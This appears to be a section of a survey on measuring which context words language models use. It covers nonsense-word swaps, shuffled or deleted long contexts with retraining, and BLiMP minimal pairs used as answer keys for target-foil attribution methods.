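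The swap also changes the verb being tested, from "states" to "finds" in the example. This matters most in English, where always choosing the more common form was right for 65.9% of the originals but only 42.5% of the nonsense sentences. The original verbs were therefore easier to predict even without context. In Italian, this baseline was almost the same for both sets, so the Italian gap is probably the cleaner measurement.

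In the nonsense sentences, the models never gave their highest probability to either form of the target verb, a change that accuracy doesn't measure. They gave it to common words that would have been plausible there. The test therefore compares two continuations that were both unlikely under the model, which is enough to test grammatical number but shows little about what the model would write.

### Weaknesses of the English test

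The English results are based on 41 original sentences, so a gap of 6.9 points corresponds to fewer than three sentences. They cover only two constructions, and the swap had opposite effects on them. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause separated the subject from its verb, as in "the girl the boys like is", but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when two verbs shared a subject, as in "It presents … and states".

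Gulordava and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from ambiguous originals such as "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" would also be grammatical, as a noun. The random replacements tended to remove this kind of ambiguity. The overall English gap averages a large loss on one construction and a large gain on the other, so it describes neither well.

The nonsense sentences also lose some of their grammar. "Presents" takes an object, but "stays" normally doesn't, so "It stays the shuttle" would be grammatically odd with any noun in place of "shuttle". The procedure matched part of speech and inflection but not the arguments each verb requires. Choosing replacements from verbs that take the same kinds of objects would fix much of this.

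Even a perfect swap would produce text that hardly anyone writes, and this strangeness could cause some of the drop. The broken sentences left by deletion raise the same problem, but it is milder here because function words and endings stay intact. The test also cannot show which content words mattered, because they all change at once.

*Language Models as Models of Language* reports that BERT, a transformer, later beat recurrent networks on the nonsense sentences too. But BERT isn't autoregressive, so this is only indirect evidence about autoregressive models.

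Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, made a similar swap throughout the training data. They trained some versions of the autoregressive model Pythia-1B on ordinary web text and others on the same text with random content words, then tested each version on the kind of text it was trained on. They measured reliance on meaning as the difference in loss (the average negative log-probability of the next token) between the two kinds of version. This difference was smaller for models first trained for 500 steps on an artificial language with grammatical structure but no words than for models first trained on nested and crossing brackets.

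The size of the difference is hard to interpret on its own. A randomly chosen noun is unpredictable, so the loss rises even for a model with perfect grammar. Comparing models on the same text, as Mita and colleagues did, is more informative.

### Invented words and the two-by-two design

Another option is to use invented words. Researchers call the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem with the "slithy toves". Mita and colleagues also use the name for their texts, though their replacements are real words. An invented word has no other words that it usually appears with, but its ending can still mark it as a plural noun or a past-tense verb.

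Comparing normal sentences with Jabberwocky sentences shows the effect of removing familiar words while keeping the grammar intact. It doesn't show whether meaning and grammar help separately or only together. To find out, researchers add a scrambled version of each, which gives a two-by-two design. The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Each represents a model's average accuracy in choosing between "are" and "is" over many sentences like the ones shown.

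| | Grammar intact | Order scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | The keys to the cabinet ___ (0.90) | cabinet the to keys the ___ (0.55) |
| Invented words | The florps to the mabbet ___ (0.75) | mabbet the to florps the ___ (0.50) |

With real words, intact structure raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.90, an effect of 0.35. With invented words it raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.75, an effect of 0.25. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

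interaction = (0.90 − 0.55) − (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10

Structure helps even when the words are meaningless, but it helps more when they mean something. We get the same interaction if we start from meaning, which adds 0.15 in intact sentences and 0.05 in scrambled ones. A researcher who ran only the two intact conditions might take 0.15 as the general effect of meaning, although two thirds of it depends on word order.

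An interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the four accuracies, in the table's row order, were 0.98, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.50. Structure would add 0.38 with real words and 0.40 with invented ones, so the interaction would be slightly negative. In odds, however, structure would multiply the chance of success by about 33 with real words and by 9 with invented ones. Accuracy cannot go above 1, which compresses differences near that limit, so it is safer to report the target-foil log ratio as well.

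The invented words bring a practical problem. A tokenizer will probably cut "florps" into several pieces, so the two versions differ in length. Scrambling has side effects too, since it breaks up familiar pairs such as "to the" along with the grammar. (Studies of long contexts also use shuffling, where much more text is available to recover from.)

### What large models do with invented words

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that handle grammar. They showed each of six open models, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, ten sentences labelled as correct or incorrect and asked it to judge another. Some sentences followed ordinary grammar, while others followed artificial rules about position, such as making "doesn't" the fifth word, as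 in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter".

For each rule, the researchers estimated how much each neuron (a single number computed inside the network) affected the choice between "Yes" and "No", and kept the top 1%. They then replaced every English word with an invented one, using the same replacement each time the word appeared, and repeated the procedure. The neurons that mattered for ordinary English grammar largely mattered for its invented-word version too. The neurons that mattered for the position rules in English overlapped little with those that mattered for ordinary grammar in invented words.

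They also tested this by holding the English-grammar neurons at their average values, which significantly lowered accuracy on the invented-word sentences that followed ordinary grammar. This is better evidence than overlap alone, because it shows that the shared neurons affect the answers. However, judgements of invented-word sentences were closer to chance than judgements of English, so the ability these neurons supported was fairly weak.

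The shared neurons might detect a misplaced last word rather than hierarchical structure, which would explain some of these results more simply. Every incorrect sentence in the ordinary-grammar set came from swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a", so the examples shown in the paper all end with an article. A model could learn from the ten labelled examples that a certain word never comes last in a correct sentence, and this would also work with invented words. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues warn that asking for grammaticality judgements may make a model more sensitive to grammar than it is in other tasks.

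In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) used a version of the two-by-two design to compare models. They gave 16 models the same 750 sentences in each condition and, within each model, measured the distance between the internal vectors for every pair of sentences. Agreement between two models is 1 if they order these distances in the same way and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

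Agreement was highest for natural sentences. It was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for Jabberwocky sentences and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Replacing just one noun, verb or adjective with an invented word left agreement at about 0.48.

Structure added 0.03 to agreement when the words were invented. With real words it added at least about 0.10, since natural sentences scored no lower than those with a single replacement. The interaction is therefore about 0.07 or more, so most of the effect of structure on agreement appeared only when the words were meaningful. On a set of sentences written by people for brain research, the differences between the three altered conditions were smaller.

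Wu and Khosla removed function words from their lists and shuffled the rest, so "structure" here includes words like "the" and "of". This may not matter much, because in another test, where they altered the text for only one of the two models, agreement fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when they scrambled all the words and to 0.21 when they also removed most function words. A larger limitation for explaining predictions is that two models can agree about which sentences are similar and still predict different next words. Half of the 16 models were also not autoregressive.

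In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to produce unfamiliar language from a description. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen with and without its step-by-step reasoning, OLMo, and a Llama base model, which was trained only to predict text. None of the prompts contained an example of the output.

In one task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. When GPT-4o was told to write an ordinary English story, the listed pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in its output. When it was told that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the median was 56.6%. Both prompts listed the pairs, so their presence in the prompt can't by itself explain their use. Llama's output, unlike the other models', didn't differ reliably between the two prompts.

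Another task required each sentence to have a second verb marked with "-qw". All the models produced such verbs, and they chose less related ones when the rule stressed that the verbs should be unrelated. In the translation tasks, some models matched the answer key exactly, including in one task where the answer shared no characters with the prompt.

These results are good evidence against the idea that models only repeat familiar surface patterns. They are weaker evidence about which words matter to a prediction, because the instructions were in plain English and the models could use their full meaning. The story measure also lets a model score well by stringing rare letter pairs together without any consistent grammar.

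### Whether invented words remove the meaning

Invented words can still carry some meaning in a sentence, although the two-by-two arithmetic treats them as meaningless. Andrew Ingraham, a Massachusetts schoolmaster, published the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes" in 1903. We can tell from it that doshes are countable and that a gostak distims them. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, show that language models can recover far more than this from longer passages. In one passage full of invented words, a model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

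One of their examples is close to a controlled perturbation. They disguised an online post asking whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw, and OpenAI's o3 reconstructed it as a question about the food additive MSG. When they restored a single word, "Netherlands", the model wrote about Dutch smoked beef in sandwiches instead. That word had such a large effect only because the surrounding grammar had already narrowed down what the post could be about.

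In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.1 translate nonsense versions of 150 passages, each about 557 tokens long, back into English. They then compared the vector of each translation with that of the original. The similarity averaged 0.59, against 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. Replacing every content word with "BLANK" gave the same 0.59, so the model didn't need to see which words were repeated.

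Much of the information seems to come from the parts of the text that the swap leaves unchanged. Similarity fell to 0.50 when Lupyan and Yang also disguised prepositions and auxiliary verbs, and to 0.48 when they removed capitals and numerals. Memory also helps, since the only passage that the model recovered completely came from *Great Expectations*, with a similarity of 0.99. But memory explains only part of the result, because unpublished student essays averaged 0.61, compared with 0.69 for texts on the same topics that the model had seen in training. The similarity score is rough, and in the middle of its range it can't distinguish a translation with the right gist from one with a few correct details.

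If the model can guess some of the meaning of a Jabberwocky sentence, then the 0.75 in the illustrative table already includes a contribution from meaning. The 0.15 difference between normal and Jabberwocky sentences would then understate what meaning adds, and the 0.25 for structure "without meaning" would partly reflect meaning that the structure conveys.

How serious this is depends on the model and the text. Lupyan and Yang report that only reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, do the translation well. Other instruction-trained models do it badly, and base models can't do it. Most of the tests in this section use short sentences and no reasoning, so little meaning probably leaks through. Still, a base model that fails to translate may have picked up some of the meaning, because base models are also poor at following instructions.

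The leak matters more for some predictions than for others. Working out that "florps" are probably keys would help a model a lot in choosing between "jingled" and "ticked", but not between "are" and "is", because the plural ending already determines that choice.

People can infer meanings this way too, though less well. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a 600-word children's story full of invented words. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of the word that had replaced "cricket", compared with none of those who hadn't read the story.

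Random real words have a different problem, since they bring their own meanings. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, collected ratings of 200 sentences from five datasets of odd or impossible statements. Raters judged only 45.5% of the sentences purely nonsensical, and 24.5% after reading a short context written by a language model. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from the lowest rating to nearly the highest after a description of lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run. The raters agreed only weakly with each other, and the study did not use Gulordava's sentences, but "honesty insurance" may likewise have some meaning for a model.

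Running both kinds of swap on the same sentences would therefore be useful. If accuracy falls with random real words but not with invented ones, the new meanings are probably misleading the model, as they may have done with the pedestrian rules.

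## Long contexts with words shuffled or deleted

Nonsense sentences lack meaning and are also unlike the text a model was trained on, and a model's score on them doesn't show how much each problem lowered it. One remedy is to train a model on the altered text, so that the text is no longer unfamiliar. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, did this for long passages. They shuffled or deleted words in the more distant part of the context, trained small models built like GPT-2 from scratch on the result, and measured how much predictive value each change removed.

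Older language models based on word counts used at most 10 to 20 tokens of context, and recurrent networks used about 200, but transformers kept improving with up to a thousand. It was unclear why the extra text helped. It might supply detailed facts or just indicate the topic and likely vocabulary.

### Usable information

O'Connor and Andreas measure usable information, which is how much a given type of model can improve its predictions by reading some text. This can be far less than the information the text contains. In their example, the context includes a hashed password, which is a string computed from the password. Only a few passwords would produce that string, so it nearly identifies the right one. But no known efficient program can recover the password from the string, so reading it does not help a language model predict the password.

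To measure usable information, they train one model with the extra text and another without it, then compare the two losses. A third model, trained with an altered version of the text, shows how much of the benefit the alteration removes. They call this share the ablated information:

ablated information = (loss with altered context − loss with full context) ÷ (loss without that context − loss with full context)

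Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the full context, 3.10 without the distant part, and 3.04 when the words in the distant part are shuffled. The distant text lowers the loss by 0.10, and shuffling removes 0.04 of that benefit, so the ablated information is 0.04 ÷ 0.10, or 40%. It would be 0% if the change did not raise the loss, and 100% if the altered text helped no more than leaving the distant part out.

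### What shuffling removed

The models were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words. Each model received 512 tokens of altered text followed by up to 512 tokens of normal text, and predicted the normal part. O'Connor and Andreas report a mid-range condition, where the predicted token is among the first 256 after the altered passage, and a long-range condition, where it is among the next 256. In the long-range condition, at least 256 tokens of normal text therefore separate the predicted token from the altered passage.

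| Change to the distant passage | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Cut the passage into groups of three words and shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the groups of three only within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace the passage with the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |

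Word order matters even in distant text, since fully shuffling a passage removed most of its value in the long-range condition. Much of that value depends on which words are close together, because shuffling three-word groups did less damage than shuffling single words. The last row is evidence against the idea that distant text merely indicates the topic. Earlier text from the same article usually has the same topic, but it was a poor substitute for the original passage.

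Shuffling words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet it removed only 14% in the mid-range condition. The models may still have used information about who bit whom, because the loss is an average over every word in the evaluation text, and few words in an encyclopedia article depend on a detail like that.

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) tested a transformer designed for very long inputs. Shuffling the text more than 2,000 tokens back slightly improved the model's predictions on average, but both the order and the content of that text mattered for predicting tokens that the model could only have copied from it.

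### What deletion removed

O'Connor and Andreas also deleted whole classes of words and added padding at the start to keep the length constant. In the mid-range condition, the context lost 20% of its usable information when only nouns were kept and 13% when nouns and verbs were kept. When only names and quantities were kept, it lost 39% in the mid-range condition and 31% in the long-range one, so distant text provides more than names to reuse. Keeping only function words was considerably worse than keeping only content words.

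In the long-range condition, models given only the content words of the distant passage predicted slightly better than models given all of it, even though deleting words cannot add information. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text made it harder for the models to memorise accidental details of the training data, since perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) differed by roughly 11% between training text and new text. They tried to exploit the effect by filling the padding with nouns and verbs from even further back. This brought no real improvement, raising usable information by 0.2% in the mid-range condition and lowering it by 0.6% in the long-range one.

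The paper's abstract reports that shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything except nouns each caused a loss of less than 15% in both the mid-range and long-range conditions. But the body of the paper reports a 55% loss from shuffling within sentences in the long-range condition, and a 20% loss from keeping only nouns in the mid-range condition.

All these percentages are shares of a small reduction in loss. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, which is a reduction in loss of about 0.04. A change that removes 41% of that reduction raises the loss by less than 0.02, and an error of 0.002 in the loss with altered context would shift the result by five percentage points. Each figure is an average over two training runs, so the difference between 14% and 16% probably means little.

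### Altering the text only at test time

Researchers usually run such an experiment by taking a normally trained model and altering only the text it reads during the test. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Gulordava and colleagues tested on nonsense sentences. Shuffling words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing them with other text did, so the network used distant words but hardly used their order.

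Another experiment deleted words more than five tokens before the word being predicted in newspaper text. Deleting the content words raised perplexity by about 65%, while deleting the same number of random words raised it by 17%. Deleting the function words raised it by about 15%, not very different from deleting as many words at random. The random deletions serve as a control because any deletion shortens the text and breaks up its sentences.

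However, a control like this cannot show how much of the 65% is due to lost information, because the network was never trained on text without nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and might have done much better if it had been. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their measured losses as upper bounds that training on altered text would probably lower.

To check this directly, O'Connor and Andreas trained another model on normal text and altered the distant passage only at test time. They sometimes cut the passage short during training so that the training included padding. Shuffling words inside groups of three again did fairly little damage. Deleting classes of words now did a lot of damage, including deletions that had barely affected the retrained models.

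The damage measured at test time therefore reflects both lost information and the effect of unfamiliar input. Suppose a normally trained model in the earlier illustration has a loss of 3.16 on the altered text. The formula gives 0.16 ÷ 0.10, or 160%. A change cannot remove more information than the passage contained, so at least part of this damage must have another cause. A retrained model can learn to ignore a useless passage, so its loss should stay near 3.10 at worst.

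### What a retrained model can tell us

The experiments with and without retraining test different models. Their results therefore don't establish that retraining shows how much the words mattered, or that any further damage at test time comes only from the strangeness of the text.

A normally trained model may use words like "of" and "by" to work out how distant nouns are related. A model trained without those words may learn to get nearly the same information from the nouns and their order. Deleting the words would then worsen the first model's predictions, even though the second model could do without them. Retraining therefore shows whether a type of model can do without certain words, not whether an existing model uses them.

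The same trade-off is well known from image recognition. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of them with a uniform value, in both the training and the test images.
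3. Train new networks on the altered images and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the drop with the drop after removing random pixels.

If an attribution method finds the pixels that matter, removing them should reduce accuracy faster than removing random pixels. Many popular methods did no better than random. A network that recognised 76.68% of normal images recognised only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar input, which is a strong reason to retrain the network before measuring accuracy.

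Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the attribution scores. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the original network very likely used the removed pixels too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

Words in a text often carry overlapping information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier might rely entirely on "great", but once that word is removed, a retrained classifier can use "liked". They therefore recompute the importance scores after each round of removal, so that "liked" can move to the top and be removed next. With this correction, they found that no attribution method was consistently the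 most faithful across their text classifiers and tasks.

A good ROAR score can also be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a test in which attribution maps were blurred with a standard filter, which cannot add information about the network. The blurred maps still scored better than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because removing solid patches of an image destroys more than removing scattered pixels. The experiments cover only images, but removing a whole phrase might similarly score better than removing scattered words.

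### The cost of retraining

O'Connor and Andreas needed roughly 100 training runs, which was feasible because their models and dataset were small. Training a large current model separately for every change would take far too much compute.

Training one model to handle text with different tokens missing takes less computation than retraining a model for each test. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned text classifiers on batches in which half the examples were intact and the other half had a random share of their tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. The same model can then make predictions on both intact and masked text. Hase and colleagues similarly proposed training on examples with most of the tokens removed, so that such inputs would not be unfamiliar to the model.

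Madsen and colleagues also object that retraining can leak the correct answer. If an attribution method chooses which words to remove partly by using the correct label, the pattern of gaps may reveal that label to the new model. O'Connor and Andreas's experiment avoids this problem because its shuffles and deletions don't depend on the word to be predicted.

These classifiers started from models already trained with a mask token. For autoregressive models, *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) proposes word dropout, or leaving out random words during training. It found that GPT-2 predicts poorly from incomplete contexts without such training. Word dropout prepares a model for missing words but not for shuffled ones, and the resulting model still differs from the one people use. The other main remedy is to keep the model unchanged and replace the words with fluent text.

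### Grammar inside the sentence

The results on distant text are little evidence of how a model handles the sentence it is completing. O'Connor and Andreas point out that most of their predictions came right after plenty of intact text, and that they did not study grammar within sentences. Their finding that distant function words hardly matter is therefore compatible with Linzen and colleagues' finding that a network given only nouns failed on nearly half of the sentences with an attractor.

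Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, studied grammar within sentences by training GPT-2 small from scratch on several altered versions of Wikipedia. They altered the test sentences in the same way and tested whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 72.7% with normal English, 67.0% when random function words replaced the original ones, and 60.7% when function words were removed.

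The effect of removing function words varied a great deal between kinds of grammar. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 68.5% to 54.0%, close to guessing, while accuracy on agreement between a name or noun and a word like "herself" stayed at 94.8%.

Yang, Getz and Wilcox also deleted the function words only at test time. The model trained on normal English lost the most accuracy, and the models trained with function words unrelated to the sentence structure lost the least. All of them were trained on text with function words throughout, so text without them should have been about equally different from what each model was trained on. The unequal losses therefore suggest that some of the drop in accuracy came from reliance on the deleted words. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model trained on normal English also started with the highest accuracy and had the most to lose.

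### Removing a word's contribution inside the model

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, avoid both strange text and retraining. They run the model once on the normal text and keep track, layer by layer, of how much of the final result came from each input token. The logits for the next token then split into a sum:

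logits = contribution of token 1 + … + contribution of token i + a remainder that belongs to no token

One method removes a token by subtracting its contribution and applying the softmax function to what is left. The token's importance is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the next word.

The split adds up exactly, but subtracting a word's contribution doesn't show what the model would have predicted without that word. In a transformer, attention weights set how much each token draws on the others, and Oh and Schuler keep these weights as they were in the full text. If "keys" changes how much weight "cabinet" gets, that influence remains after they subtract the contribution of "keys".

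They applied the method to OPT-125M, an autoregressive model with about 125 million parameters. For each of 162,882 predicted words, they took the most important earlier word and checked how it was related to the predicted word. The most common relationship was word association, where two words appear together more often than expected by chance, as "wedding" and "groom" do. Syntactic dependency, a direct grammatical link such as the one between a verb and its object, was second. Coreference, where two expressions refer to the same person or thing, was the least common.

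| Relationship, in the order added to the statistical model | Improvement in fit (log-likelihood) | Size of the effect (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Association between neighbouring words | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| Association within the same document | 3,195 | 1.29 |
| Syntactic dependency | 1,982 | 1.06 |
| Coreference | 26 | 0.12 |

The lead of word association over syntactic dependency is smaller than it appears in the middle column. Grammatically linked words are often associated too, and the statistical model attributes the overlap to whichever relationship is entered first. In the last column, which compares all four relationships at once, syntactic dependency is close to word association.

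A second test measured how often the highest-scoring earlier words were grammatically linked to the predicted word. They were linked 56% of the time, compared with 29% for random words from the same sentence. The rate was highest for adjectives and their nouns (83%) and for compound nouns (80%), both of which have strong word associations. Direct objects matched 70% of the time despite a weak association with their verbs, so association cannot explain all the matches.

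When tested on coreference, the method mostly found repeated words. When the predicted expression was a singular proper noun, the top-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing 61% of the time, and most such nouns were exact repetitions. For personal pronouns the figure was 27%, worse than the 37% achieved by always choosing the most recent pronoun.

These results agree fairly well with those of O'Connor and Andreas, who also found that content words and local word combinations carried most of the usable information. The agreement gives this finding some support because the methods have different weaknesses. But both studies used small models and English text, and larger models may rely more on grammar and reference.

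### Tests on newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated O'Connor and Andreas's retraining experiment on a large recent model. The newer studies alter the text only at test time.

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how well Llama-3.1-8B predicted a 30-token target from increasingly long stretches of the text before it. The model saw each stretch once in normal order and once with all the words shuffled, which showed how much more the normal order helped. Across ten collections of text and speech in seven languages, the advantage per token fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance from the target. At 100 tokens it was about a tenth of what it was at 10, and it was still measurable at close to 1,000.

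It was about a tenth as large for text 100 tokens back as for text 10 tokens back, and it was still measurable at close to 1,000 tokens.

This supports the finding that order matters at a distance, but it can't show how much of the advantage of ordered text comes from the information that shuffling removes. Llama had no training on shuffled text, so unfamiliarity may also have contributed. Barenholtz ran controls with random sequences of tokens, and shuffling them made almost no difference. But those sequences are equally strange before and after shuffling, so they don't test whether unfamiliarity contributed to the result for normal text.

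In a further test, he shuffled only one distant stretch and left everything nearer intact, a design closer to that of O'Connor and Andreas. The order within that stretch still helped, but the benefit shrank faster with distance.

Milder shuffling does little harm even without retraining. In *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025), moving 5% of the words by up to five tokens lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on questions about scientific papers by 0.6%. Moving so few words leaves most local word combinations intact, so shuffling all the words could still have a large effect.

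## Sentence pairs that differ in one word, used as an answer key

The experiments on long contexts measure the value of whole classes of words, averaged over many predictions, so they can't be used to check whether an attribution method picks out the right word in a particular sentence. Testing this requires sentences in which one earlier word clearly settles the choice between two continuations, and linguists already have many. They call two sentences a minimal pair if they differ in one or a few words and the difference decides a single property, usually whether the sentence is grammatical.

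### BLiMP

The best-known English collection is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*; Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of grammar. One pair is "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Both sentences in a pair have the same length and nearly the same words, so length and vocabulary can't explain much of the difference in probability. To get so many matched pairs, Warstadt and colleagues had a program fill in templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Some of the sentences are implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so the difference between them still comes from grammar.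 This argument works for comparing two probabilities but is less safe for attribution, where a word may get a score just for being odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises the templates for producing sentences with little structural variety.

Twenty people judged five pairs from each set. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual judges matched it 88.6%. GPT-2 was right on 81.5% of all pairs, and a model that counts word sequences was right on 61.2%. GPT-2 reached 99.6% on words like "herself" and "themselves", slightly better than individual people.

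"Katherine can't help himself" is wrong only if Katherine isn't a man. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on stereotyped pairings of names and genders, as linguistics textbooks do. These pairs therefore test a model's associations between names and genders as well as its grammar.

Researchers still build collections of this kind. Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025) published 8,400 Dutch pairs in *BLiMP-NL* and wrote ten pairs for each of the 84 types by hand.

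### Turning the pairs into an answer key

A BLiMP pair supplies a target and a foil for the same text. After "Katherine can't help", the target is "herself" and the foil is "himself". We also know from grammar which earlier word decides between them, because the pronoun has to match the gender of the person it refers to. Yin and Neubig used that word as an answer key in 2022. A good explanation of why the model chose "herself" instead of "himself" should rank "Katherine" first.

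The paper uses rules to find the deciding word automatically. When the two sentences differ in a verb, the deciding word is the verb's subject. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse/mice", it is "this". In "Amanda was respected by some waitresses/picture", it is "respected", since only people and animals can respect anyone. The paper's text mentions 12 types of sentence from five areas of grammar, but its tables list 11.

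The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion. Both are autoregressive but far weaker than current models, so the results are useful mainly as a history of how researchers came to use foils. They are weak evidence of how a model from 2026 would behave.

### Three scores, with and without a foil

Yin and Neubig compared three attribution methods. Two of them use gradients. The gradient g for a word has one number for each number in the word's vector, showing how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly. Write q(target) for the model's output for the target, and x for the word's vector. The plain scores are:

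gradient norm = |g₁| + |g₂| + …

gradient × input = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

erasure = q(target) with the full text − q(target) with the word's vector set to zero

The gradient norm is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word helps or hurts the target. The other two scores can be positive or negative. Erasure is slower because it requires running the model again for every word.

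Yin and Neubig get the target-foil version of each score by replacing q(target) with q(target) − q(foil). An invented example with two-number vectors shows why this can change the ranking.

| | "help" | "Katherine" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for "herself" | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Gradient for "himself" | (0.6, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| Difference | (0.0, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.0) |
| Plain gradient norm | 0.8 | 0.4 |
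| Target-foil gradient norm | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The word "help" ranks first by the plain score, even though it affects "herself" and "himself" almost equally, because both are natural after "can't help". Subtracting the gradient for the foil removes most of this shared effect, and "Katherine" then ranks first. If the vector for "Katherine" is (1, 0.5), its plain gradient × input score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35, and its target-foil score is 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

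### Marking the answers

Yin and Neubig measured agreement with the key in three ways. The easiest to interpret is the mean reciprocal rank. For each sentence, they ranked the words from highest score to lowest and divided 1 by the position of the deciding word, then averaged the results over all the sentences. A perfect method would score 1, and a method that ranked the deciding word first in one sentence, second in another and fourth in a third would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.58.

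The score depends heavily on the length of the text. With four words and one right answer, ranking the words at random gives an average score of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.52. BLiMP sentences are short, and random ranking reached 0.72 on the "Katherine" type. A result of 0.7 is therefore no better than random on that type, though it would be good for a sentence of twenty words.

### What the foil changed

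Here are some of the mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2. In each pair of numbers, the plain score comes before the target-foil score.

| Example | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help **herself** | 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.81 | 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.96 |
| A sketch of lights **doesn't** appear | 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| Tracy praises those lucky **guys** | 0.41 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.68 |
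| Phillip was lifting this **mouse** | 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.98 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.35 |

On the "Katherine" sentences, both plain gradient methods did much worse than random, which can only happen if a method consistently ranks some other word higher. Adding the foil raised both above the random score.

Yin and Neubig report that adding a foil usually helped more when the deciding word was further from the blank. In their full results for GPT-2, the deciding word was on average at least two words before the blank in seven of the sentence types, and the foil helped in all 21 comparisons (seven types and three methods). In the other four types, the deciding word was usually right before the blank, and the foil helped in only 2 of 12 comparisons.

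This pattern probably arises partly because the plain methods often give the highest score to the last word before the blank, as the "barking" example showed. In "Phillip was lifting this", the last word is the right answer, so plain gradient × input could reach its score of 0.98 without detecting anything about singular and plural. That score is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is good.

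GPT-Neo doesn't show the same pattern. The foil helped in 12 of the 21 comparisons with a distant deciding word and in 6 of the 12 with a near one. Most of the benefit was in erasure, which improved on 9 of the 11 types. On "this mouse", adding a foil to erasure lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.35 for GPT-2 but raised it from 0.55 to 0.76 for GPT-Neo. The claim that foils improve explanations is therefore better supported for erasure than for gradients, and for GPT-2 than for language models in general.

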